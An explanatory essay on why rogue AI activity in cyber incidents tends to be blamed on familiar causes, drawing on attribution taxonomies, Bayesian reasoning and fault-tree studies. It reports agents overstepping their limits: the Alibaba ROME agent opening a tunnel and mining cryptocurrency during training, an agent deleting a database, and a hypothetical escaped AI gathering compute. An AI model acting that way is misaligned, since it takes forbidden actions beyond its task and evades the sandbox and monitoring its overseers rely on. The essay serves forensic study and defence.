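# How unexplained cyber incidents caused by rogue AI get blamed on familiar causes

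## How defenders decide what caused an incident

Security teams attribute most break-ins, thefts and outages to causes they have seen before, such as criminals, hostile states, insiders, software faults, spam and ordinary bots. If an AI system acting on nobody's instruction caused an incident, investigators might blame one of these instead because they had not considered that an AI could be responsible.

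Rogue AI activity means actions by an AI system that no human, including its developer, instructed or authorised. Either an agent can overstep the task set by its operator (the person or organisation that runs it), or an AI can run with no operator, for instance as an unsupervised copy on rented or stolen computers. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or an account. Neither form requires malice. An agent that deletes a customer database because deletion looked like the quickest way to finish a clean-up job also counts.

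In a human-directed AI attack, an agent carries out most of the work on the orders of a person or group. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* describes the best-known example, which the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets and automated 80 to 90 percent of the operation. The same article warns that operators could also lose control of a very capable agent, which might then become "a threat actor in its own right". It rates that outcome as improbable but serious. The two situations could look much alike to the victim, since they differ in whether somebody gave the order.

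### From an alert to a culprit

In a hypothetical case, a monitoring tool at a retailer raises an alert at three in the morning because a service account, a login used by software rather than a person, is copying customer records to an address outside the company. At this stage, called detection, the tool has matched the activity to a rule (large transfer, odd hour, new destination), and the alert contains no other information about the cause.

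The next step is triage, when the analyst on duty, who has other alerts waiting, decides whether this one is worth investigating. VERIS, Verizon's vocabulary for recording incidents, has four values for the result: confirmed, suspected, near miss and false positive. To pick one, the analyst has to guess at a cause, such as a rescheduled backup, a script with the wrong settings or data theft. This guess is a default explanation, the familiar cause an investigator assigns before looking for an unusual one, and it is often based on a few minutes' reading. If the analyst settles on the backup, the inquiry ends and nobody will reopen the file unless something else goes wrong. An innocent default explanation is therefore harder to correct than a sinister one.

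If the analyst suspects theft, responders contain the incident by disabling the account, changing its password, blocking the outside address and taking the server off the network. They would take the same steps whoever was behind the transfer. They may also lose evidence, because restarting a machine erases anything held only in its memory.

Forensic investigators then reconstruct events from logs and copies of disks. They most urgently need to learn how the intruder got in, what the intruder touched and whether the intruder is still there. Suppose the team finds the account's password in code that an employee published by mistake. This is the second point at which someone chooses a cause, and the choice looks easy because a leaked password explains the transfer and has a clear fix. The team removes the password from the code, issues a new one, brings the server back and writes its report.

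Most investigations stop once investigators know enough about the cause to restore service. Managers want to resume business and regulators want to know whose data was taken, so they seldom ask for more. Attribution, the judgement of who or what was responsible, is a further job that falls largely to police forces, intelligence agencies and the bigger security firms, which can compare traces across many victims.

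Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often attribution is left incomplete. It draws on more than 31,000 incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who should not have had it. Its breakdown into outsiders, insiders and business partners covers 22,345 breaches, and outsiders account for 88 percent. But the breakdown by kind of outsider covers only 16,491. Since Verizon leaves unknown values out of its sample sizes, this suggests that around 3,000 breaches were traced to an outsider without a record of what kind. The gap is proportionally wider for insiders, who were involved in about 2,700 breaches, because the breakdown by kind of insider covers only 1,000. These are rough estimates from rounded percentages, and some of the missing detail may exist in files that victims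 keep private. Verizon says it often lacks the specifics of a case because of a culture of secrecy and the difficulty of the work.

Stopping an investigation early usually doesn't matter much. If the thief really got in with the password, changing it shuts the thief out, and the thief's identity makes no difference to the shop.

But suppose the service account belonged to an agent that the retailer runs to answer customers' questions, and the agent overstepped that task and copied the records itself. The published password was real, but no intruder had ever used it. Issuing a new password does not stop the agent, because the company's systems pass it straight to the agent, as they would to any software that needs to log in. The copying may resume. If the agent already had what it needed, the copying may stop anyway, so the fix appears to have worked and the incident stays recorded as "stolen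 credentials". A service account is a plausible example because Verizon expects agents to use service and machine accounts.

### The lists of possible culprits

An investigator who gets as far as naming a culprit will often choose one from a list on a form. Verizon bases its statistics on a scheme called VERIS (Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing), which breaks an incident down into an actor, an action, an asset and an attribute (what happened to the asset). VERIS's *Threat Actors* (2014) defines actors as "entities that cause or contribute to an incident", whether or not they meant to. An AI system would easily meet this definition.

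VERIS sorts actors into three categories, External, Internal and Partner, and the Queensland Government uses the same three in its guidance to agencies. Each category is divided into varieties. VERIS's *Actor Variables* (2014), which gives the lists for version 1.3, names twelve varieties of external actor, including employees' relatives, competitors, former staff, organised crime, terrorists, nation-states and "force majeure", which covers nature and chance. The internal list consists of thirteen kinds of staff, among them cashiers, security guards and software developers. Neither list has an entry for an AI system. The listed motives include grudge, fear, fun and ideology. An agent that took a forbidden shortcut would fit best under "convenience", or under "not applicable", which VERIS reserves for unintentional acts.

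Those lists date from 2014, and VERIS has been updated since. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group that maps VERIS onto other security frameworks, works with version 1.3.7. It is therefore certain only that the 2014 lists have no AI entry, but nothing in Verizon's current description of the categories suggests that one was added later. In 2026, Verizon still gives criminal groups, lone hackers, former employees, governments, God, "Mother Nature" and random chance as examples of external actors, and employees, contractors and interns as examples of internal ones.

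VERIS offers a wider choice of codes for actions. A VERIS label file more recent than the 2014 lists has codes for damage by meteorite, vermin and volcanic eruption. It also has several codes that an analyst who didn't suspect an agent could reasonably apply to its misbehaviour: "technical malfunction or glitch", "programming error", "misconfiguration" and "unapproved workaround or shortcut". Each matches a default explanation. The analyst would then record the actor as whichever employee set up the software or owned the account.

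In Verizon's method, an analyst who cannot name the actor can record it as "Other" or "Unknown". "Other" means that the contributor knew the value but found no VERIS entry for it, and these cases stay in the count. "Unknown" means unmeasured, and these cases drop out of the sample. An incident caused by an AI can therefore be counted under "Other" if the investigator has worked out that an AI was responsible, but it drops out if the investigator records the actor as "Unknown". Verizon's quality screen also requires each incident to have at least one known category of action and, unless it is a confirmed breach or a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline, at least seven recorded details. These rules are sensible for a statistician, but they make unexplained incidents the most likely to be missing from the figures that people later use to judge what usually causes incidents.

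The other widely used vocabulary is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format in which organisations exchange data about threats between their computers. The current version from the standards body OASIS Open, *STIX v2.1* (April 2025 revision), lists thirteen types of threat actor, none of which is an AI: activist, competitor, crime syndicate, criminal, hacker, accidental insider, disgruntled insider, nation-state, private-sector, sensationalist, spy, terrorist and unknown. The standard uses these types to describe what "the individual or group" is.

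STIX has a separate list of roles that includes "agent", but in the older sense of someone who carries out attacks, on their own behalf or at another's direction. The closest an analyst could come to recording an AI with no operator would be to list an actor of type "unknown" in the role "independent". The standard classes self-running software as malware. OASIS Open describes a worm as a program that "usually executes itself without user intervention", and provides a link for recording which threat actor wrote it. The standard also has a seven-step scale of skill. OASIS Open defines the top step, "strategic", as state actors, so an analyst who gives an intruder that rating also attributes the intrusion to a state.

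OASIS Open calls its list of types an open vocabulary, so any organisation can add "AI system" to it. But someone would have to think of adding it, and the new value would help only where other people's software and analysts recognised it. A shorter scheme documented by the security-data company Tenzir also has no entry for AI. Its *Threat actor* list contains nation-state, cybercriminal, hacktivists and insider, with "unknown" and "other" at either end. These lists are good evidence of which culprits the profession has expected to meet, but weaker evidence of what a sharp investigator could imagine under pressure, because a missing category does not stop anyone from considering it.

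When security analysts see the same servers, programs and habits in several intrusions but cannot tell whose they are, they give the cluster of activity a provisional name. Google's Mandiant uses UNC, for "uncategorised", and a number. Microsoft uses Storm and four digits for a cluster that is "newly discovered, unknown, emerging, or developing". Of the tools in common use, these provisional names are the best suited to an unfamiliar kind of culprit, because analysts can track an actor for years without deciding what it is.

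The labels are less neutral than they look. The review of 2025 in Verizon's report already describes UNC3886 as a "China-nexus group" and equates UNC6040 with ShinyHunters, a known gang of data thieves. Holding labels are also meant to be temporary, and Microsoft eventually converts a Storm cluster into a named actor or merges it into an existing one. Microsoft gives each category of actor a weather name: Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Tempest for the financially motivated, Tsunami for companies that sell attack tools, and Flood for influence operations. Its table has no category for AI systems.

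Microsoft's naming scheme could misclassify an AI with no operator. Before giving an actor a full name, Microsoft aims to know its infrastructure, tools, victims and motivation, according to The Record, a security news site. Analysts could collect the first three as usual, but they would have to infer the motivation, and an AI that stole computing power to keep itself running would look financially motivated. If it also borrowed tools from a known gang, analysts would be more likely to treat the two as one actor. Microsoft and its competitor CrowdStrike now map their names for actors onto each other's, so a mistaken merger at one firm could spread to the other's customers. This is conjecture about a kind of actor Microsoft has not needed to name, and the company could add a weather term for it at any time.

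### Weighing one cause against another

Every investigator works with a hypothesis set, the list of possible causes they actually consider. It is sensible to start with base rates, which are how often each cause accounts for incidents of a given kind, before looking at the details of the case. These rates vary with the kind of incident chosen. State-affiliated actors figure in 14 percent of all breaches in Verizon's data but 23 percent of those in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, so an analyst in Warsaw should start with more suspicion of a foreign government than the worldwide figure would support. Experienced investigators do something similar by feel. Verizon's *Data Breach Digest*, a collection of its investigators' cases, treats the recurring combinations of actor, action, asset and attribute as a "scouting report" on what to expect.

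The details then shift the balance. How far they should shift it is the subject of Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Prior odds compare two explanations before the new evidence, and posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

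Suppose there is a puddle on the kitchen floor, in a household where spilt drinks cause nine puddles for every one caused by a leaking pipe. The prior odds of a leak against a spill are 1 to 9. Someone mops up, and an hour later the puddle is back. That would happen nine times in ten with a leaking pipe, but perhaps one time in twenty after a spill, if someone spilt another drink. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.05, which is 18. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1 in favour of the leak. The leak is now the more likely explanation because puddles from spills rarely come back. The wet floor alone did not change the odds, since both causes wet the floor.

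The same calculation shows how much evidence it takes to attribute an incident to an unusual cause. Suppose the prior odds of rogue AI activity, against all the familiar causes together, are 1 to 1,000. This figure is invented for illustration, not measured. OASIS Open places "almost certain" at 95 on a scale of 100, which as odds is 19 to 1. Moving from 1 to 1,000 to that level takes a likelihood ratio of 19,000. Likelihood ratios multiply when the clues are independent, so three clues that are each 27 times likelier under the AI explanation would be enough. An analyst who starts out doubtful and requires such clues is reasoning well. Most of the time the clues will not appear, and the familiar cause will be the true one.

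Leaving the AI off the list is a different mistake, and no amount of evidence can correct it. In the kitchen example, if the water is coming from the refrigerator, a householder who considers only spills and pipes will grow more confident that it's the pipe each time the puddle returns, and will call a plumber. The arithmetic is correct at every step, but the refrigerator was never given any odds for the evidence to multiply. A vague allowance for "something else" would not have led anyone to look behind it.

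An analyst who considers rogue AI as a possible cause still has to choose which other cause to compare it with. Commands that arrive faster than anyone can type give a large likelihood ratio in favor of rogue AI over a human intruder working by hand. The ratio is close to 1 if the alternative is an AI attack directed by a human, because an agent issues commands just as fast under human direction.

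## The fault-tree experiment and causes missing from the list

Most lists of possible causes end with a catch-all category, such as "Other" in VERIS. A short list would do little harm if people noticed how much it left out and gave that category more weight. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people do this, using lists of reasons a car might not start.

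### The car that would not start

A fault tree is an engineer's diagram of the ways a system can fail. The failure sits at the top, broad causes branch out below it, and each splits into more specific ones. Engineers put probabilities on the branches to estimate how safe a reactor or a dam is, so a cause missing from the tree adds nothing to the estimated risk. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

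The tree for the car had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. These branches listed details such as headlights left on and cold weather. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Ninety-three college students saw the whole tree. Another 29 saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and other-engine branches. All of them estimated how many of every 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start were delayed by the problems in each branch. The instructions included a warning that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

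The causes of car trouble don't depend on which diagram a student sees, so students with a pruned tree should have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave that category 7.8 percent and gave starting, ignition and mischief a combined 39 percent. Students with the first pruned tree, which left out those three branches, should therefore have given "all other problems" 46.8 percent, but they gave it 14 percent. Students with the second pruned tree should have given it 61.1 percent, but they gave it 22.7 percent.

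The psychologists repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Thirteen mechanics saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" 6 percent. Sixteen saw the first pruned tree and gave that category 21.5 percent, when the figure should have been 44.1 percent.

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, which seems a little harsh. A useful comparison is what people would have answered if they had forgotten those branches entirely and scaled up their other estimates to total 100 percent.

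| Group and pruned tree | Missing branches forgotten | Actual answer | Missing branches fully counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first tree | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students, second tree | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, first tree | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

*Share given to "all other problems"*

On the first tree, the students answered almost exactly as if they had forgotten the missing branches. Forgetting them would stretch the battery's share from 26.4 to 43.2 percent, and the students put it at 43.2. The mechanics' answers were about a third of the way from forgetting the missing branches to counting them fully. The size of the mechanics' advantage is uncertain because there were so few of them in each group, but a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found a similar advantage. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were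 more accurate than people who knew less, though they still adjusted too little for the missing branches.

The benchmark is what other people said when they saw the full tree. Nobody checked their answers against repair records, and they may have been quite wrong about ignition systems. But the groups can't all be right, because they were judging the same cars. A second study replicated the result and, oddly, also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less common.

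The students and mechanics were estimating how often things happen in general, with no broken-down car to examine. A mechanic who has the car can test the starter motor, and a security analyst can test a suspicion about an incident. But both tend to test for the causes already on their list.

### Why the leftovers get too little

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the habit of judging things likely when examples come easily to mind. The students knew that cars have ignition systems, but nothing in the pruned tree brought them to mind. Slovic and colleagues also cite a study of people living on flood plains, who seemed not to worry about losses larger than those from the floods they remembered from recent years.

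Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, proposed a less damning explanation, that people remember the missing causes but assign them to other branches. Someone whose tree has no starting-system branch might reasonably count a corroded connection under "battery". Another possibility is that people trust the diagram because they assume whoever drew it would have included anything important.

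Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested these explanations separately in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They varied how credible the story behind the tree was. To isolate availability, they had people come up with causes as a separate task, and to see how ambiguous the categories were, they had people sort causes into them. Availability was the broad problem, and ambiguity made the problem worse wherever a tree's designer could not remove the ambiguity. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, even though people had clear ideas about what a credible tree looks like.

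Both of the surviving explanations apply to security work. An analyst may not think of an AI at all, or may have a good description of what the agent did but file it under "misconfiguration" because that category exists and roughly fits. Prompting analysts to consider unusual culprits would help with the first problem, but the second requires sharper definitions of the categories.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, offer a rival account. They suggest that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, and then adjust too little. With four categories, each starts at 25 percent. This can't be the whole explanation of the car experiment, because someone who started at 25 percent and moved part of the way towards 46.8 would end up above 25. The students gave 14, and even the mechanics gave only 21.5. But the account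 does imply that lengthening the list could introduce a different error. Adding "rogue AI" as a fifth category would start it at 20 percent, whether or not the evidence supports that figure.

The best-known general theory of such effects is support theory, from Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*. Its central idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different numbers. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A rather than B is

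P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s stands for support. The theory's other assumption is that a vague description usually has less support than the same event spelt out in parts. Say the named branches of a pruned tree have a support of 6 between them and "all other problems" has 1. The leftovers then get 1/7, or 14 percent. If somebody spells them out as a faulty starter, a bad ignition coil, vandals and so on, their support might rise to 4, and they get 4/10, or 40 percent. Nothing about the cars has changed.

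The same thing happens with causes of death. One group in Tversky and Koehler's experiments put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58 percent. Others judged the parts separately, giving heart disease 22 percent, cancer 18 and other natural causes 33, for a total of 73 percent.

Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100 percent. In experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reported in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, the total was sometimes above 100 percent and sometimes below. The formula therefore needs repair, but the finding that describing a possibility in more detail raises its judged probability does not depend on the formula.

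People give too little weight to a vague "something else", but they can give too much to a vividly described rogue AI. Slovic and colleagues warn that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence. Their example is recombinant DNA research, where leading researchers raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms and soon regretted mentioning it. A security team that spends a morning imagining rogue agents will probably rate them as more likely afterward, even though it has learned nothing about how often they occur.

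### The catch-all and its missing prediction

The leftover category also appears in philosophy of science. Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, called it the catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something not on this list". Probabilities have to add up to one, so the catch-all must include any chance that all the named theories are false. Shimony also wanted every seriously proposed theory to start with a probability high enough that good evidence could lead people to accept it.

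So the catch-all can have a prior probability, but the next step in Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis were true. The probability of a fingerprint on the window, given "something not on this list", depends on what the something is. In *Rationality and Objectivity in Science*, Salmon (1990) thought it was hopeless to estimate this kind of probability for scientific theories, because that would mean predicting the future course of science. Salmon advised comparing the named theories with one another and leaving out the catch-all, which is roughly what a busy investigator does. This works well for finding the best theory on the list, but that theory may still be poor.

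In an invented case, someone logs in to an administrator's account from an unfamiliar address one night and moves six thousand appointments at a chain of dental clinics. No records are missing, nobody asks for money, and the patients now have shorter journeys. The analyst initially assigns a probability of 0.40 to criminals, 0.20 to a hostile state, 0.10 to an insider, 0.25 to a software bug and 0.05 to any unlisted cause. Each listed cause is unlikely to produce this evidence, with a probability of 0.01 for criminals, 0.02 for a state, 0.01 for an insider and 0.001 for a bug.

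To weigh the four named causes, the analyst multiplies each cause's prior by the probability of the evidence under that cause, then divides by the total. The products are 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 for criminals, 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004 for the state, 0.001 for the insider and 0.00025 for the bug, which add up to 0.00925. Criminals and the state therefore get about 43 percent each.

Both leading suspects fit the evidence poorly, even though their shares make this look like a close race between strong ones. Criminals would behave like this one time in a hundred, and a state one time in fifty. The evidence had a probability of about 1 percent, averaged over the four causes. The shares add up to 100 percent however badly every suspect fits, because the analyst has scaled them up to that total, just as the students raised the battery's share.

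A low figure like that is only a hint. Any sufficiently detailed evidence is improbable (the chance that exactly 6,014 appointments move is tiny under every theory), so a low figure matters only if some other cause would have made the evidence much more likely. The analyst can't learn from the catch-all whether such a cause exists. The share for unlisted causes could be anywhere from zero, if they never produce such evidence, to 84 percent (0.05 / 0.05925), if they always do.

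To get further, the analyst has to name a specific cause. Earman (1992), in *Bayes or Bust?*, calls this shaving probability off the catch-all and giving it to a new theory. Suppose the new theory is a rogue AI, perhaps a scheduling agent from another company that overstepped its task, and that it would produce this evidence with probability 0.5. The result depends heavily on how much probability the analyst moves from the catch-all to the new theory.

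| Cause | Four causes only | Rogue AI with a prior of 0.01 | Rogue AI with a prior of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 43% | 28% | 43% |
| Hostile state | 43% | 28% | 43% |
| Insider | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| Software bug | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Rogue AI | not listed | 35% | 0.5% |

*Shares among the named causes; whatever remains unlisted stays out of the sum*

A rogue AI is the leading suspect if its prior probability is 0.01, but barely worth investigating if the prior is 0.0001. The evidence is identical in both cases, so the disagreement is entirely about how common such AIs are.

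The 0.5 is also questionable, because anyone can invent a culprit to fit evidence they have already seen. A ghost intent on cutting travel times would have moved those appointments with probability 1, and we reject that explanation only because its prior is so low. "Some rogue AI or other" could do a thousand different things, few of them involving dentists, so its probability of producing this evidence is much lower than 0.5. The probability might well be 0.5 for a scheduling agent that overstepped its task, but then the prior has to be the one for that narrower explanation.

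More than one cause may be missing from the list. Somebody could have told an agent to rearrange the bookings, as a prank or to show off a product. If that explanation also has a prior of 0.01 and fits the evidence equally well, it and the rogue AI each end up with a probability of 26 percent. An analyst who adds only the rogue AI repeats the original mistake of leaving out a possible cause.

### How much to leave for causes nobody has named

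The analyst's 0.05 for unlisted causes was a guess. The philosopher Kyle Stanford would probably call it too small, at least for fundamental science. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Stanford studied scientists who argued by elimination: they listed the possible explanations, ruled out all but one and accepted the one that remained. This method fails if the true explanation isn't on the list, and Stanford argues that scientists' lists have repeatedly left out serious alternatives that later scientists accepted.

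One of Stanford's main cases is Darwin's theory of heredity, which held that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs and carry the parent's features to the child. By Stanford's account, Darwin failed to conceive of the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material. The evidence of the time fitted that idea well too. Stanford argues that if scientists of this quality kept overlooking good alternatives, today's scientists are probably overlooking some as well.

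Fahrbach (2011), in *How the Growth of Science Ends Theory Change*, replies that this history is mostly old. Science has grown so fast that most scientific work is recent, and the most successful theories have held steady throughout that recent period. This is a good defence of chemistry but a much weaker one of incident reports, because nearly all of security firms' enormous number of past cases date from before agents could run most of an intrusion. Even Verizon's 2026 report covers breaches only up to October 2025, a month before Anthropic disclosed the Chinese campaign.

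Chakravartty (2008), in *What You Don't Know Can't Hurt You*, argues instead that a better theory may well turn up, but the sound parts of the old one can survive in it. The same is often true of incident reports, since a report can name the wrong thief and still be right that a password was stolen. At the retailer whose own agent copied the customer records, however, the report was wrong about the stolen password.

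The most useful reply for investigators is *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2015), which uses a Bayesian model to show that failing to find an alternative to a theory can be evidence for it, because the failure suggests that few alternatives exist. The strength of this evidence depends on the search. A team can truthfully write that it knew of no other explanation whether it spent a week trying to think of other culprits or closed the case within hours, but the statement is evidence only in the first case.

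A rogue AI resembles the ignition system left off the pruned tree, which every student had heard of but hardly anyone counted. People have been writing about the possibility for decades, so it isn't strictly an unconceived alternative in Stanford's sense. That is better news for investigators than Stanford's history would suggest, because reminding them of a known cause is much easier than coming up with a new one.

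### Never listed, or listed and doubted

When a team blames criminals for an incident that an AI caused, the team may never have thought of an AI. Or someone may have thought of it, judged its probability to be one in ten thousand, and sensibly investigated the criminals first. The table for the dental clinics shows how hard it is to tell these two cases apart from the outside. An analyst who never listed the AI and an analyst who gave it a probability of 0.0001 both put criminals and the state at 43 percent, and they would write nearly the same first report.

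The two analysts' estimates diverge when more evidence arrives. Suppose two more independent clues turn up, each 50 times more likely under a rogue AI than under any of the four familiar causes. The analyst who gave a rogue AI a starting probability of 0.0001 goes from 0.5 percent to 21 percent after the first clue and 93 percent after the second. The analyst who never listed a rogue AI still has criminals and the state tied at 43 percent.

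A wrong first guess is therefore weak evidence that a team had a blind spot. The investigators' actions before they knew the answer are better evidence. If they asked a colleague for the logs of the company's own agents, for example, that suggests an agent was on their list of possible causes, even if the written report never mentions one. A line marked "other" suggests very little. Later recollections are also weak evidence, because people who know the culprit can easily remember having wondered about it.

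## Alibaba's training servers: an agent taken for a misconfiguration or a break-in

The dental clinic case was invented, but researchers linked to the Chinese technology group Alibaba met a real one while training an agent called ROME. Their technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mostly about how to build and train such agents, and it describes the incident in two paragraphs of a section on training data. Those paragraphs drew little outside attention until March 2026, when the head of another AI company posted them on X, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026).

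ROME is a model for programming jobs that take many steps. Its makers trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. In each attempt, or episode, the model ran code in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to control outgoing network traffic. The system kept a record, called a trace, of each episode.

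Early one morning, the firewall of Alibaba Cloud, the group's server-rental business, flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Something was probing machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team met urgently and treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, such as misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

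The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with the traces. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed the agent starting the steps that led to the traffic. No task included instructions to do this. In the most striking instance, the agent opened a tunnel from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which can let an outsider reach back in. The team also reports that GPUs, the chips used for training, had been mining cryptocurrency.

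### Stolen computing power

Cryptocurrency mining means running huge numbers of calculations in competition for new coins. It is most profitable on somebody else's computers, because the owner pays for the hardware and electricity while the miner keeps the coins. No files or chips go missing. Training slows down and the bill goes up, but training keeps GPUs busy anyway, so heavy GPU use doesn't look unusual. The Alibaba team got its first warning from the firewall, not from training metrics.

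Criminals were stealing computing power from Alibaba's cloud customers long before ROME existed. Trend Micro's *Cryptojacking attacks target Alibaba ECS instances* describes malware that targets the company's rented servers, and closely related malware that targets Huawei's. *Suspicious Mining Process Creation Event*, the security company Elastic's guide for analysts who get a mining alert, attributes such activity to "adversaries" from the start. Its list of known mining files includes "aliyun.service", which uses Alibaba Cloud's Chinese name.

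The combination of a miner and an outgoing connection is familiar enough to be used as an exercise. *SecRespond* (2026), a set of tests for AI systems that respond to break-ins, includes a server on which an intruder has opened an outgoing connection and installed a disguised miner. Anyone who had practised on such cases would have suspected a break-in from Alibaba's alerts.

The other guess, misconfigured controls, was also sensible, because the sandbox was supposed to restrict outgoing traffic and forbidden traffic had got out. A faulty rule may have been part of the cause, but it could only let traffic through, not start a miner. Misconfiguration alone could therefore explain the alarm only if the alarm was false and the traffic was harmless.

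A break-in would explain the mining, the probing and the tunnel. It would also explain why the trouble came back, because intruders usually leave themselves a way to restart, and the intruder in *SecRespond* leaves four. So the recurrence was a good reason to keep investigating but weak evidence against an intruder. However, a break-in would not explain why the activity coincided with the agent's episodes. A thief who controlled the servers would lose money by stopping the mining whenever the agent stopped running code.

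Researchers who study how an AI might escape human control also expect it to steal computing power. In one scenario in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI that has escaped its developer gathers computing power and money, and pays for more computing through cryptocurrency accounts. Cryptocurrency mining on someone else's servers therefore fits both a criminal and a rogue AI, and is little help in telling them apart. An analyst with no other evidence should suspect criminals, because they are far more common.

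### Matching the alerts to the agent's records

Comparing alert times with an agent's records is a simple test, but it is weaker the more often the agent was active. A training run usually has many copies of a model working at once, so some copy is running code at almost any moment. Suppose some copy is running code 90 percent of the time, and ten alerts arrive from an unrelated cause. The chance that all ten coincide with the agent's activity is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰), so a perfect match would be little evidence that the agent caused them.

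Now suppose the suspect episodes fill only 5 percent of the time. An unrelated cause would then produce ten matches about once in ten trillion tries (0.05¹⁰). These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes the alerts are independent, which they would not be if a single event set off a burst of them. The Alibaba team wrote of "specific episodes", which suggests the stronger version of the test, but it did not publish the number of alerts or the share of the time those episodes filled.

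A convincing match between the alerts and the agent's tool use rules out causes unrelated to the agent, such as an intruder elsewhere on the servers, but not causes that work through the agent. A commenter in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, suggested that the agent might have installed a malicious software package. Programming agents often install packages, and a malicious one could have opened the tunnel and started the miner by itself, with the alerts still coinciding with the agent's tool use. The commenter also pointed out that a tunnel from outside is almost useless to an agent already on the server, but very useful to an attacker who isn't.

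Tampered software is a serious alternative explanation. *aiAuthZ* (2026) mentions tampered versions of LiteLLM, a popular library for connecting software to AI models, which users downloaded about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. If something similar happened at Alibaba, the team guessed correctly that there was an outside break-in, and the agent only let the intruder in.

The contents of the logs could settle the question. *AgentSight* (2025), a monitoring tool, links an agent to events on a machine in three ways: it traces which program started which, checks how soon an event followed the model's output, and looks for commands from that output in what the machine then did. Mining by a poisoned package would pass the first two checks, because the agent's own command set it off, but it would fail the third, because the model would have written a command to install something,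 not to mine.

The Alibaba team read the logs, but its statement that the agent initiated steps which "led to these network actions" could describe either a command to mine cryptocurrency or a command to install a bad package. A competent team would probably have noticed the difference. Nobody else can check without an extract from the logs.

A person could also have steered the agent without breaking into anything. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) describes an attacker in a group on the workplace chat service Lark who gave somebody else's agent what looked like an ordinary job. The agent used its owner's GPUs to train a model for the attacker. In logs, that would look like an agent taking computing power on its own initiative, unless the investigator also read the attacker's message. The Alibaba team says the task prompts didn't request mining or tunneling, but its account doesn't cover other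 text the agent may have read while working, such as instructions hidden in a file.

### The same incident without the records

The team could make this comparison because it had both the firewall's alerts and the developer logs, which are an AI company's own records of what its models were asked to do, what they did, and what they wrote while reasoning. Developer logs also helped identify OpenAI's agents as the intruders in the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, though *Deviant Machines* (2026) describes the agents' purpose as still contested.

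If ROME had probed an unrelated company's network, that company's analysts would have seen scans from an Alibaba Cloud address. They would have blocked the address, perhaps sent Alibaba a complaint, and recorded the source as a hijacked cloud server. That conclusion would have been reasonable, because criminals often hijack cloud servers. The evidence against it would have been in Alibaba's training records, which the analysts would have had no reason to request.

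*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) sorts investigations of AI systems by the investigator's level of access. The highest level includes the system's inner workings and training data, the middle level includes logs and traces, and the lowest includes only inputs and outputs. An outside victim often has even less, because they see some network traffic but don't know that an AI system is involved.

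Even a cooperative developer may be unable to help. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) names two main kinds of evidence, the application's source code and the log of the agent's observations and actions, and allows for cases where the log lacks the crucial entry. Running the task again is a poor substitute for that entry, because an agent that mined cryptocurrency once may not do so again. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the personal assistant OpenClaw, warns that the same inputs need not produce the same traces.

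### Doubts about the case

The two paragraphs in *Let It Flow* don't give dates, task descriptions, the number of episodes, the name of the cryptocurrency or the amount of computing power used to mine it. The Block asked Alibaba and the lead author, Weixun Wang, for comment and got no immediate response. An entry in an international database of AI incidents, OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), doesn't independently confirm the account. It consists of an AI-generated summary, and the reason it gives for classifying the case refers to an unrelated lawsuit.

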